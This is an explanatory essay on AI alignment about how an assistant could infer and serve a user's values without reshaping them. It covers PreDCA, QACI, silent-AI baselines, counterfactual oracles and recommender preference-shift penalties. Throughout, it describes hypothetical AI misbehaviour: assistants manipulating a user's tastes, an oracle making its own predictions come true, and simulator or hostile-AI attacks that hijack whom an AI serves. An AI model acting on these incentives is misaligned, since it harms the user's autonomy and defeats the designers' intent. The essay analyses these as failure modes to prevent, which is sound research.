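In practice, researchers infer preferences from behaviour by assuming a particular form of planner, and the results are often useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what travellers want, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. The theorem doesn't make such a system useless, because people choosing a route to work are probably sensible enough for the assumption to do little harm.

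Rawat and Rust also show that even if people choose rationally, apart from chance variation, their choices reveal only differences between the long-run values of their options. A common solution is to assume the reward for one option in each situation. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still fit past behaviour perfectly while getting the rewards wrong, and it may mispredict what people will do when their circumstances change. Researchers can also assume what people want in order to infer what they believe. Those studying professional tennis players assumed that servers want to win, and with some further restrictions could then work out what the players believed about their serves.

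The choice of assumption matters more when we allow for irrationality. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) discusses three models of imperfect choice that remain ambiguous even when an analyst has seen what a person picks from every possible menu. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) recovers a unique preference using only choices among two or three options, but it relies on its own model of how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning what to do. It proves that, depending on how such a person learns, either some methods can recover their preferences or no guarantee is possible.

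Sometimes the observer has to intervene to learn what a user prefers. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) models a user with a form of confirmation bias, who plays down bad results and clings to earlier expectations. Such a user may keep choosing the worse option forever, so watching for longer doesn't reveal what they would prefer. The observer can identify the preference through a series of interventions in which the user receives no reward, if the observer knows what kind of bias to expect.

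Predictive accuracy can help us choose between models. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences and decision errors together, and predicted new choices better than it did by fitting preferences alone. Its subjects were language models, but the same test could expose a bad model of a person. It could not separate the model in which Marta loves tea from the one in which she hates it and always chooses badly, because both predict that she will ask for tea tomorrow.

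Designers could also try to make people fit the assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether they could get people to express their preferences in a way that fits a chosen model. Changing how people express their preferences may be as harmless as explaining a questionnaire. But if Marta's assistant did this, her answers would fit its model better whether or not the model was right about her.

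## Using the human as they were before the AI acted

If the problem is that the assistant changes Marta, its designers could have it serve her as she was before it arrived. They could define its goal as whatever she valued at a particular moment, such as the morning someone first switched it on. She was painting in the evenings then, so the assistant would keep her supplied with paper, regardless of what she says about the feed by spring.

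Nothing the assistant does later can change what Marta valued that morning, so an assistant with a sensible model of the evidence gains nothing by getting her to love the feed or by forging a page in her old diary. It also has some reason to leave the present Marta alone, since the earlier Marta would presumably have objected to anyone drugging her.

The designers still have to define "Marta that morning" and "what she valued" precisely enough for an AI to apply. Vanessa Kosoy and Tamsin Leake have each tried to do this mathematically. Under Kosoy's definition, the AI looks for a person among all the agents in the universe, and under Leake's, it looks for a file the person opened.

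### Looking for whoever could have stopped the AI

Kosoy, who leads a research group on the mathematical theory of agents, named her proposal Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). It builds on *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. As Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), infra-Bayesianism deals with learning when the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. In the physicalist version, a hypothesis describes the whole universe from outside, including the AI, instead of only predicting the AI's sensor readings.

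Each hypothesis Θ covers both physical facts and the outputs of programs. The AI can therefore test whether a program is running somewhere by checking whether the physical world would look different if the program had produced a different output. PreDCA treats people as programs that take in observations and put out actions.

*Detection* comes first. An agent H is a *precursor* of the AI, G, if H could have prevented G from existing:

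H is a precursor of G in Θ if there is a policy σ such that, when H follows σ in Θ, G never runs

Marta is a precursor because she could have sent the box back. Her cat is also a precursor if it could have chewed through the cable at the right moment. An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does cannot be a precursor, so Kosoy concludes that if the AI modifies people, only the unmodified versions count as precursors.

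*Classification* picks out the user from among these agents. Kosoy's first outline used a rough classifier to tell humans from animals, other AIs and more unusual agents. A later version, set out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), relies on causation. If an AI starts running in a room with its user, who sees everything it prints and is filmed by its camera, the two at first affect each other faster and more completely than the AI and anyone else do. This influence can be measured by supposing that the AI acts at random and calculating how much another agent's observations would reveal about its actions, then doing the same in the other direction. The user is the agent with the fastest and most complete mutual influence with the AI, and the AI serves that agent as they were before its influence began.

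*Assistance* requires a utility function U, which for present purposes is the same thing as a reward function. PreDCA scores each candidate by how hard it would be to do as well by chance:

g(H | U) = −log₂ Pr_π [ U(π) ≥ U(H*) ]

Here H* is what the person actually does and π is a policy drawn at random. A candidate is more probable if the person does well by it, and less probable if it takes a long program to describe. With K(U) for the length of the shortest description,

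Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_π [ U(π) ≥ U(H*) ]

so the most probable candidate is the one with the highest g(H | U) − K(U).

Suppose Marta painted on 18 of the last 20 evenings before the assistant came, and that a random policy tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to paint. About one random policy in 5,000 would paint at least as often as she did, so "Marta values painting" gets 12.3 bits. If describing it takes 5 bits, subtracting them leaves a score of 7.3. A contrived function that rewards exactly what she did each evening, including the two exceptions, gets the full 20 bits, because only about one random policy in a million would match her record. But it takes perhaps 17 bits to describe, so it scores only 3. A function that penalizes painting gets almost no bits, because nearly every random policy would have painted less than she did.

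The result depends on how one draws the random policies. If coin tosses determine them, the contrived function's score rises by one bit with every choice Marta makes, while a description of the brain that produces those choices has a fixed length. Over a long enough life, the formula would imply that all she wants is to do exactly what she does. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a related measure on which such a function typically scores about zero, because it takes as long to describe as the behaviour it rewards.

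Kosoy presents this as a way to do what Armstrong and Mindermann argued was essentially impossible. It avoids their theorem by adding the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. That assumption seems right for Marta's painting, but under the formula, someone who keeps failing to give up smoking might well count as valuing cigarettes. Kosoy suspects, though she calls this speculation, that a mature version would also take into account some of a person's inner mental life, which could help in the smoker's case.

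The AI then chooses its own policy by adding up over hypotheses. Leaving aside the infra-Bayesian treatment of uncertainty, it maximises

Σ_Θ P(Θ) · E_Θ[ U_Θ ]

where U_Θ is the utility function of whoever the user is according to Θ. So if two hypotheses disagree about who the user is, the AI gives weight to the wishes of both people.

### Asking a question that nobody asked

Leake, who co-founded the research organisation Orthogonal, took from PreDCA the idea of serving a fixed user in the AI's past. To make the AI more likely to pick the intended human and not, for example, a nearby fly, Leake proposed searching for data instead of agents. A file of several gigabytes of random bits is very unlikely to occur anywhere else in the universe, so it can mark a place and time. Orthogonal argues that it is easier to point an AI at such a file, and at the human causally connected to it, than at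 something like diamonds, which designers would first have to define in terms of physics. The drawback is that whoever answers gets the power to decide what the AI does.

In Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), a computer generates a random file, which serves as the "question". The user opens it, sees noise, and sends back a file of her own, say, a few days later. The AI starts only after she has replied. Its goal depends on what she would have sent back if the question had contained something else, such as a request to describe a good future, which she never actually reads.

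Leake and Persson write this as a formula. With the hypothesis about the universe fixed, and in simplified notation, the weight of a possible answer r to a counterfactual question q′ is

QACI(q′)(r) = Σ_γ Loc( Future(γ_q(q′)), Sign(r, q′) )(γ)

The function γ_q takes a replacement file and returns the world as it would have been with that file in place of the noise. Future gives the range of worlds that could follow. Sign attaches a long tag to the answer r, computed from r and the question. Without the tag, a short answer such as "yes" would appear in many places unrelated to Marta. Loc assigns a weight to each way, γ, of locating the signed answer in those later worlds. The sum of the weights measures how strongly the definition counts r as what she would have said.

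To locate a file, Loc assigns weights to pairs of programs. One program splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other puts the world back together with a different file. A pair gets more weight if it is simple, runs quickly, and produces altered worlds that share most of their past with the original. This last criterion lowers the weight of programs that "replace" the file by also rewriting Marta's childhood.

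The first question is fixed in advance and asks for a good way of scoring the AI's possible actions. Marta can answer with a finished piece of mathematics, or with notes that become the next question to another counterfactual Marta, who starts from the same Sunday. Leake regards the whole chain as a form of long reflection. In the simplest version, the AI then averages over its hypotheses h about where the files are:

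Score(a) = Σ_h w(h) · u_h(a)

Here a is an action, w(h) is the weight of hypothesis h, and u_h is the scoring function that Marta would have returned if h is right. The AI can't compute any of this exactly, but Leake expects it to make good guesses, much as people can guess what a friend would say without simulating the friend's neurons.

### Finding the right person in the right world

Both definitions can pick out the wrong thing. Kosoy asks where an agent's boundary lies, and whether a person's outputs are muscle contractions or the signals at the edge of the brain. If engineers attach sensors to someone's muscles, the AI may learn to pick out the sensors instead. She hopes that a general mathematical test for agents will determine the boundary, but it isn't clear what result that test would give for an actual human.

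Kosoy's definition of a precursor also fails when a hypothesis makes it certain that Marta switched the AI on. Supposing that she didn't then contradicts the hypothesis, so the calculation has no sensible result. Kosoy suggests also checking vaguer versions of the hypothesis that don't specify whether Marta switched it on.

A harder problem arises if the AI comes to believe it is in a simulation. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses may conclude that someone in another universe is simulating its experiences, because that hypothesis can be simpler than one that specifies the AI's place in our universe. The simulators would count as precursors, since they could have declined to run the simulation, and the AI might mistake one of them for its user. This can happen even if the simulators don't exist, as long as the AI believes in them. Kosoy credits Paul Christiano with describing this kind of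 attack.

Kosoy's original defence was to discard any hypothesis with a precursor that was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. That requires a good classifier, and she said she had no concrete plan for building one. In the later version, the AI keeps only hypotheses in which it finds exactly one user inside the tight causal loop. A critic objected that simulators could alter small details so that they were in the loop and the human was not. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to match everything the AI observes, including the human's responses to the AI, so the human's loop can't become much looser. She was more worried about a simulation so coarse that the human in it no longer counts as an agent, in which case the definition might have to accept coarse agents too.

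Kosoy also conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar starting beliefs and mostly shared evidence, will end up believing similar things. Anyone who simulated the AI's surroundings convincingly would have to simulate the user as well, so the user should find the simulation as credible as the AI does. If so, a hypothesis could mislead the AI only if the user would also have reason to believe it. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether people are agents of the kind it describes.

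In QACI, the danger is that someone other than Marta produces the file. A hostile AI that appears after the counterfactual question could fill its surroundings with correctly signed answers that suit its own goals. Loc therefore uses only the worlds that Future weights most heavily, which should be those soonest after the question, when Marta is still the only one answering. The designers would also give the AI two large bodies of data to identify our world, one made before the question and one after it, perhaps including a copy of Wikipedia.

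Leake expects accidental matches to add only harmless noise to the average, but is less confident about hostile ones. An alien AI might generate so many files that one of them matches, especially if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. Leake asks for help from people who know more physics. Replacing the average with a bargaining rule that makes threats less effective would be one partial defence.

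### What a question can do to its reader

If an AI could ask a counterfactual Marta any question, it might search for the one that makes her write whatever is easiest to satisfy. Dai feared this kind of search for extremely persuasive arguments, but here the AI would run it on someone who exists only in a calculation and can't object.

Leake replies that the AI doesn't write the questions. The designers write the first one, and each later question comes from a previous Marta. This removes the AI's opportunity to search, which is an improvement over an assistant that chooses what to say to her every evening. But a long chain of people passing notes to themselves can still drift, or one of them can have an accident. Leake suggests that users run many branches in parallel so that later ones can notice and ignore a bad answer. That should work for accidents, which affect one branch at a time,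 but less well for an error that Marta finds convincing, because every branch begins with the same Marta.

She can also tell that she is in the counterfactual, because the real file contains noise and hers contains a readable question. Leake answers the worry that this might drive someone mad by saying that some people understand the idea well enough to carry on with the task. If that is right, designers would have to choose the user partly for this ability, and few people have had a chance to demonstrate it.

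The user can also ask for the result of any computation, however large, and some programs may be dangerous to run or have output that is dangerous to read. Leake says that users must choose computations carefully, and could avoid ones that need a lot of compute until they had proved them safe. Someone else might also launch a dangerous AI during the counterfactual interval, which Leake lists as an open problem.

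### The state of the two projects

Neither proposal is close to being buildable. Kosoy renamed PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and later "Computational Superimitation". In 2023 she described it as an informal model, to be followed by a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions and then by a realistic one. An early version of the underlying framework could not represent a wish that certain computations not happen, such as the wish to prevent suffering in a simulated mind. She has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

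Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), mainly works on the underlying theory. The posts listed under Kosoy's name include a 2025 paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory. In an unsuccessful funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy calls Physicalist Superimitation one of the possible alignment protocols. According to ALTER (2026), an Israeli organisation that gives the group some administrative support, the work continues and has funding until about the end of 2027.

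QACI has a more complete formula, but several of its parts are placeholders. Leake and Persson put a question mark next to their choice of bargaining rule, and they have not settled how to guarantee that nobody computes the signatures in the wrong place. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents*, Leake's running index, mostly lists posts on the mathematics and philosophy. The design also needs an AI that tries only to solve the mathematical problem it is given and can affect the world only through its answer. A commenter on Leake's explanation pointed out that such an AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to be useful, so nobody could start with a weak version and gradually make it more capable.

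### Old values and earlier influences

Even if the AI could locate the past Marta perfectly, she might not be the right person to serve. The AI can combine her old values with current facts. If her paints turn out to be toxic, an assistant that serves the earlier Marta's wish for health will tell her to stop using them. But her values may also change for good reasons. She might join a choir, find that she loves singing, and lose interest in painting without any help from the assistant. An assistant tied to the earlier Marta would go on promoting painting. If the earlier Marta cared about remaining a painter, it would even have a reason to talk her out of the choir.

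Kosoy does not consider this kind of lock-in a serious concern, because a person's present preferences can already include a wish for humanity to flourish and develop. Leake argues similarly, distinguishing instrumental values, which serve some further end, from terminal values, which people hold for their own sake. On this view, people should revise their instrumental values as they learn, but they would not want to lose their terminal values, which include *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how their other preferences may change. A reasonable user in QACI would ask for a world in which people can reflect and decide for themselves, rather than for one television programme forever.

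This is a good reply if the user already has sensible meta-preferences. Leake concedes that people don't have fixed terminal values in practice, and often can't tell the two kinds apart. If Marta had never thought about whether a friend, a teacher or an assistant should be allowed to change her tastes, the AI would have to follow an opinion she had not yet formed. If she had firm but foolish views about it, the AI would preserve those too.

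Marta may also have been influenced by others before the assistant arrived, for example by ten years of recommended videos or her mother's strong opinions about cola. Using Marta as she was then excludes the assistant's influence but counts the effects of everything earlier as her own values. Kosoy's preference for simple utility functions might remove some of these effects, if they look like complicated exceptions to a simple set of wants. But a critic of PreDCA doubted that any formula could separate widely shared values from the quirks of a civilisation, and thorough manipulation can leave someone with very simple wants.

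Choosing an earlier date doesn't solve this. At four, Marta had never seen a feed, but she had no settled taste for painting either, and her parents influenced nearly everything she wanted. Ordinary updates to the assistant raise the same problem. If each version takes the day it was installed as the starting point, the second will serve whatever preferences the first one gave her.

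## Using the human as they would be if the AI had stayed silent

The designers could allow for changes like Marta's discovery of singing by having the assistant serve her as she would be now if it had done nothing. Under this standard, the *silent-AI baseline*, the assistant buys sheet music if she would have joined the choir anyway, but disregards her love of the feed if she took to it only because the assistant kept showing her clips. The assistant cannot change this baseline, just as it cannot change the past Marta, because nothing it shows her tonight can alter what would have happened had it shown her nothing.

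### Repairing a riggable process

Armstrong and colleagues prove that this idea can make any learning process uninfluenceable, meaning that background facts settle the answer and the AI can only discover them. The designers keep whatever learning rule P(R | h) they already have and choose a default policy π₀. For each possible set of background facts μ, they work out which histories the default policy would produce, and apply the old rule to those histories instead of the real one:

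P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

The AI's real actions do not appear on the right-hand side. In the envelope example, the AI can still write a message and put it in the envelope, but it learns nothing from reading that message about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

The earlier example shows the effect. Left alone, Marta asks for painting (u) with probability 0.9 and for the feed (v) with probability 0.1, and persuading her lowers the AI's score by 0.2. The AI is now scored against the request she would have made if left alone. Suppose an evening that doesn't match that request scores 0.

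| What the assistant does | v worth up to 100 | v worth up to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Marta alone and does what she asks | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 |
| Persuades her to ask for u and provides it | 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 = 8.8 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 = 8.8 |
| Persuades her to ask for v and provides it | 0.1 × 100 − 0.2 = 9.8 | 0.1 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |

The assistant leaves her alone on both scales. If it persuades her to make a request, that request carries no information about what she would have asked for had the assistant stayed silent, so persuading her only destroys evidence of what it is trying to learn.

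Armstrong and colleagues also gave this kind of goal to their simple agents on the grid, using "walk east to the mother" as the default policy. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent went straight to the money without making a pointless trip to ask. When both parents would say "doctor", it collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9, whereas the ordinary agent had avoided its parents and taken the money.

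That default policy isn't silent, though. An agent on this grid that asks nobody treats both careers as equally likely, so with a silent default the formula would return "half banker, half doctor" in every world. The agent would then always take the money, whatever its parents thought. The imagined world in which the AI stays silent therefore needs some other way for the human's wishes to become known. Marta's sister might ask her, for example, or a researcher might call with a questionnaire.

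### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and colleagues count his earlier "counterfactual oracle" as a version of the same construction. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. Suppose Marta asks one every Friday how many hours she will paint that weekend. If it answers "none", she may decide not to paint, making the prediction true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy could therefore do well by discouraging her.

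To prevent this, the designers use a random device to lock away a few of the answers, say one in twenty, before anyone reads them. They score the oracle's accuracy only on those. When Marta reads an answer, the oracle gets a fixed score, whatever she does next. It can therefore raise its score only by predicting what she does on weekends when she hasn't seen its prediction.

With this method, the oracle's answer is sometimes actually withheld, so the designers can compare its prediction with what happens. But only that one answer is withheld. If Marta has already read forty predictions this year, the oracle is predicting for a Marta who has been influenced by them. The method also suits questions whose answers can soon be checked better than the question of what someone values.

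### Estimating how people would have drifted

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes using records to estimate what each user would have liked without the recommender system, since it isn't possible to stop the system and ask them. The paper represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u_t and an item as another list x_t, and the item's value to the user is the dot product u_t · x_t. A neural network takes the history of what the user was offered and chose, and estimates their next preferences. A fixed assumption about how people choose converts these preferences into a predicted choice, which the researchers can compare with the real one. Once trained, the network can simulate a choice, add it to the history and repeat, so the researchers can estimate how a recommender would change its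 users' preferences before its release.

They then need something to compare the result with. They describe using the user's initial preferences as very crude, because people routinely change. Their main proposal is *natural preference shifts*, meaning how the user would have changed with a recommender that picks items at random, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender. The penalty is

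D = Σ_t E[ u_t · x_t − u_t(safe) · x_t ]

where x_t is what the user chose under the recommender being tested, and u_t(safe) is what their preferences would have been under the random one. If Marta values a clip at 9, and would have valued it at 4 after a year of random clips, it adds 5 to the penalty. A recommender does badly on this measure if it delights people with things they would otherwise hardly have cared about.

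In the simulation, a recommender trained for long-run engagement drove a whole group of users towards the same preferences. One trained only for immediate engagement did so less. With random recommendations, the users' preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' measure, the long-run recommender scored 35% worse than the immediate-engagement one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained to avoid the penalty. The recommender trained to avoid the penalty still generated engagement. The network predicted the changes in preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules.

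Those rules came from an existing model of how preferences change, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a built-in pattern, which real users may not follow. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the penalty will apply to some harmless recommenders. They suggest treating a high score as a reason to investigate.

### Removing the reason to change someone

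The penalty gives a recommender a reason to keep users near the baseline. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) want an AI that has no reason to move people's preferences in any direction. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose, and they suggest political beliefs as an example. When the AI considers an action a, they score it as

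U(a, Z under ā)

where Z is the delicate part and ā is a default action. The AI gets credit for everything a does except what it does by changing Z, which the calculation holds at the values it would have had under ā.

Suppose Marta's assistant is deciding whether to show her the clip about mixing greens, and the default is to leave the tablet blank. It gets credit if she enjoys the clip tonight. If the clip would also give her a taste for clips and make her easier to please next week, it gets no credit for that, because the calculation uses the tastes she would have had next week if the tablet had stayed blank tonight. This removes the path in the diagram from the assistant's choice through her tastes to its reward.

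Marta's tastes may still change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that an AI trained this way may systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect of pursuing something else. Their method is safe only if that state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. They compare this with a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. This argument is weaker for Marta, who hears from one assistant every evening. They regard proving stability as an open problem.

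The algebra differs only slightly from the recommender penalty, but the difference matters in practice. If designers subtract D once from ordinary engagement, they are left with the sum of u_t(safe) · x_t, which is how much the undisturbed Marta would have valued the things the real Marta picks. Since the real Marta picks, the recommender scores higher if her tastes stay close to the undisturbed ones. That protects her from accidental drift, but it also gives the recommender an incentive to influence what she likes. The path-specific assistant has no such incentive and does nothing to prevent accidental drift.

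### Penalising every difference

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, puts the baseline directly into the AI's goal in his essay "Formal Faux Corrigibility" (2024). He wants a measure of *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and proposes

score(π) = empowerment(π) × sim( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) )

Empowerment is how much the AI's policy π increases people's ability to get results through their own actions, compared with a policy π₀ of doing nothing. V stands for the person's values, and sim measures how similar the probabilities of different values are under the two policies. Sim equals 1 if the probabilities are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Harms suggests e^(−KL) as one formula for sim, where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

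Suppose Marta would have cared most about painting with probability 0.9 if the assistant had stayed silent, and a certain plan would reduce this to 0.5. The similarity is then 0.6, so the plan loses 40% of its score. The assistant would still choose the plan if it gave Marta more than one and two-thirds times as much extra power as a plan that left her values alone. The penalty is the same whether the plan changes her values through flattery or through a good book about film.

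Harms warned that the formula was certainly wrong, and has since discarded it because he found that its measure of power could reward an AI for making the world terrible. A definition that borrowed only the comparison with silence would not have this fault.

### What silence consists of

Anyone who specifies this baseline has to decide what the imagined AI does instead of acting. If the assistant Marta bought were switched off, she would return it and buy another brand, so the baseline Marta would have spent the year with a competitor's product. Harms noticed that if people would replace a silent AI with one that went on to change their values, the real AI could raise its similarity score by making the same changes itself. Imagining that nobody ever offered Marta an assistant would help, but the designers would then have to say what she did with the money and whether her friends have assistants.

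With a *random* AI, Marta at least has a working device, but its random choices still come from some catalogue. If four-fifths of the available clips are celebrity gossip, a year of random clips will probably teach her a lot about celebrities, and the penalty will treat that as her natural development. In the simulation, users' preferences also shifted under random recommendations.

A *default policy* can be anything the designers can describe, such as keeping the paper stocked and asking one neutral question a week. This is the most practical option, and it lets the AI ask the question that pure silence leaves out. But the proof that the repaired process is uninfluenceable holds for every default policy, including one that drugs Marta on the first day. In the career example, a default of walking west would have made the father's answer correct. So the proof guarantees only that the AI can't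 influence the answer, and whether the answer is worth having depends on the default the designers choose.

People may also react to the silence itself. If her assistant suddenly says nothing, Marta might worry that it is broken or that she has offended it. In the oracle example, people who know that the device has locked an answer away may try to guess the answer. Making the silence rare or hiding it changes how people react but doesn't stop them from reacting.

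### When the silence begins

If the silence starts on the day of installation, it excludes everything the assistant has done to Marta, but the designers must imagine more and more of her life. If it starts again with each action, they have much less to imagine. The path-specific objective takes the second approach, because its default replaces the action under consideration and the assistant then carries on as usual.

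Harms came to favour a short silence as well. He imagines an AI that has a tiny chance, each minute, of freezing for that minute, and compares people's values with what they would be if it froze now. This comparison is much easier, since a minute of silence hardly changes what Marta does or whom she meets. But it also misses slow changes. An assistant that each day moved her tastes a thousandth of the remaining distance towards the feed would look almost the same as a silent one on any given day, yet after three years it would have moved them two-thirds of the way. Marta's tastes did shift towards the feed gradually, so a short silence works worst against the kind of change she most needs protection from.

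### True information

This baseline penalizes an AI for changing people even when it does so by telling them something true. Harms admitted in the essay that the comparison is a bad choice because it discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy, but he said he knew of nothing better. The penalty might even lead the AI to brainwash someone into unlearning what it had taught them, since that would bring them back to the baseline.

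Byrnes (2026) thought Harms had understated the problem, because plain facts can change what a person wants. An AI that avoided making people any different from how they would be if it had stayed silent could tell them almost nothing. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the paper in which Byrnes makes this point, argues more broadly that manipulation may have no precise definition.

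Harms replied in the comments that his penalty applies to terminal values and not to plans. An AI may change where he goes by telling him that the shop is closed, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. When Byrnes asked what a terminal goal was, Harms described taking a detour on his way home after learning that an accident had closed the road. The news changed his route but not how he judged outcomes. Byrnes then added a note to his post saying that his criticism might be overstated. He still thought the distinction was too abstract for him to build into the kind of AI he studies, which is modelled on the human brain.

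The reply deals with the shop and the closed road. The pig stories are harder, because people disagree about whether they change Marta's values or only her beliefs. If she already cares about suffering and didn't know how farmers keep pigs, the stories correct a false belief and leave her terminal values unchanged. If she comes to care about pigs for the first time, her values have changed, and she may be glad of it. Harms is willing to lose changes of the second kind, with some reason, since he also worries about an AI that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. But an assistant that withheld the stories to be safe would keep Marta ignorant in the first case too.

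Armstrong's construction and the path-specific objective don't penalize informing people, so they avoid this problem, but they have another. Suppose the assistant tells Marta about the pigs for some innocent reason and she gives up meat. If she would never have heard about them otherwise, the silent-baseline Marta still eats sausages, and an assistant that serves her will keep ordering them. It could apply Marta's concern for suffering to the new facts, as an assistant serving the past Marta could with the toxic paints, but only if she had that concern before it told her.

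### Other people's influence

The silent baseline removes the AI's influence but keeps all the others. Suppose Marta's cousin is trying to recruit her into a pyramid scheme and would succeed if the assistant stayed silent. The baseline Marta then believes in the scheme and wants to recruit her choir. An assistant that blocks the cousin's calls or explains the scheme's arithmetic moves the real Marta away from the baseline, so it incurs Harms's penalty.

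When a commenter raised this objection, Harms agreed and thought the problem was even worse. The AI couldn't even let Marta use general tools to protect herself. In the extreme case, it might manipulate her on the cousin's behalf, because that is how she would have turned out if the AI had stayed silent. The one-minute baseline was partly his answer to this. The cousin makes little progress in a minute, so the AI can help when Marta asks for protection without being far from the baseline at any moment.

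The same problem affects the version for recommenders. If users spend the rest of their day on other platforms, their natural shifts include the changes those platforms cause. A company could then judge its own manipulation against that of its competitors.

### Drifting away from reality

If the baseline is Marta as she would be had the assistant stayed silent since installation, it resembles the real Marta less over time. After a year, the two differ mainly in how they spend their evenings. After ten, the real Marta may have changed jobs because of a vacancy the assistant found, and met her husband at the new job. The baseline Marta has never met him, so an assistant that serves the baseline Marta has no good reason to care about the marriage, even though nobody manipulated the real one.

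The baseline also becomes less definite. A missed bus or a chance conversation can change the course of a life, so Marta might have become many different people without the assistant. The formula averages over them. This probably matters little for her taste in tea, but averaging the opinions of a Marta with three children and a Marta with none gives an opinion that no version of her holds.

### Checking a world that did not happen

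Nobody can observe how Marta would have turned out if the assistant had stayed silent. A company could leave the assistants switched off in some randomly chosen households and see how those people change. This would be a useful check on the estimates, but it would give an average for people like Marta, not what she herself would have become. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt report a stronger limit for their own method. No experiment can determine the quantities their objective needs, except for effects one step ahead, so designers have to calculate them from a model of how the person works.

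Carroll and colleagues also rely on such a model. It has to predict how users would respond to recommenders they have never encountered, and the researchers hope that records from many different recommenders will make this possible. The model's fixed rule for how people choose is another normative assumption. In a simulation, the researchers can compare the estimated preferences with the true ones.

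An error in modelling the undisturbed Marta could bring back the original problem. Her recent behaviour is the most plentiful evidence of what she would have been like, but a good model would discount it for the assistant's influence. If the model underestimates that influence, then each time the assistant draws her towards the feed, the estimate of the undisturbed Marta also moves towards the feed. An assistant trained by trial and error on those estimates would get more reward by changing her, even though the process is uninfluenceable in theory.

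## Using the human as they would be after ideal reflection

The silent baseline penalises an assistant for telling Marta how farmers keep pigs, even if she would be grateful to know. Another standard is what Marta would conclude if she had plenty of time, all the relevant facts and good conditions for thinking. An influence is good if it moves her closer to those conclusions and bad if it moves her away from them. The pig stories help her if she would care about pigs after this reflection, and the feed harms her if she would decide that she should spend her evenings painting.

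A Marta who has done all this thinking is an *idealised human*. An assistant that serves her can pass on new facts and accept new interests such as singing. But the idealised Marta is hypothetical, so somebody has to define her.

The definition has to start from Marta as she actually is at some point in time. If it starts after she has come to love the feed, she may reflect for years and still love it, so the assistant gains by influencing which version of her is used. To prevent this, designers still have to pick a starting point that the assistant can't influence, such as the morning of installation. Idealisation therefore still depends on the earlier baselines.

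### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers developed this idea to explain what it means for something to be good for a person. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which someone repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him as a child might lose the fear this way. Brandt wanted only the facts to change a person's desires, so he excluded the influence of loaded language, rewards, punishments, and the prestige of whoever supplies the facts. These are also some of the obvious ways to manipulate a person.

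In two 1986 papers, "Facts and Values" and "Moral Realism", Peter Railton asks what a fully informed person would want her ordinary self to want, rather than what she would want for herself. The difference matters because a Marta who knew everything would have no use for painting lessons, so an assistant that copied her wants would never offer the real Marta any. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

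### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea for a powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky illustrates the basic idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his "volition" is for box B.

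In harder cases, the AI must account for more than a fact about a box, and Yudkowsky named several ways for the extrapolation to become unreliable. *Spread* means that the AI can't predict where someone's thinking would lead. *Muddle* means that the person's wishes contradict each other. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is small if Marta would accept the conclusion after a short talk, and great if she would find it incomprehensible, in which case she can't check whether the AI has extrapolated her wishes correctly.

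Yudkowsky considered adding a "last judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it. The judge would catch an obvious disaster, but would be less useful if the outcome were far removed from anything they knew, because good and bad outcomes might then look equally strange.

### A simulated person with unlimited time

Coherent extrapolated volition describes what the AI should work out but doesn't give a formula. Nick Bostrom's term for the general approach is *indirect normativity*, which means specifying an AI's values by pointing to a process that would determine them. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses it as a utility function over possible worlds w:

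U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI then picks the action with the highest expected U.

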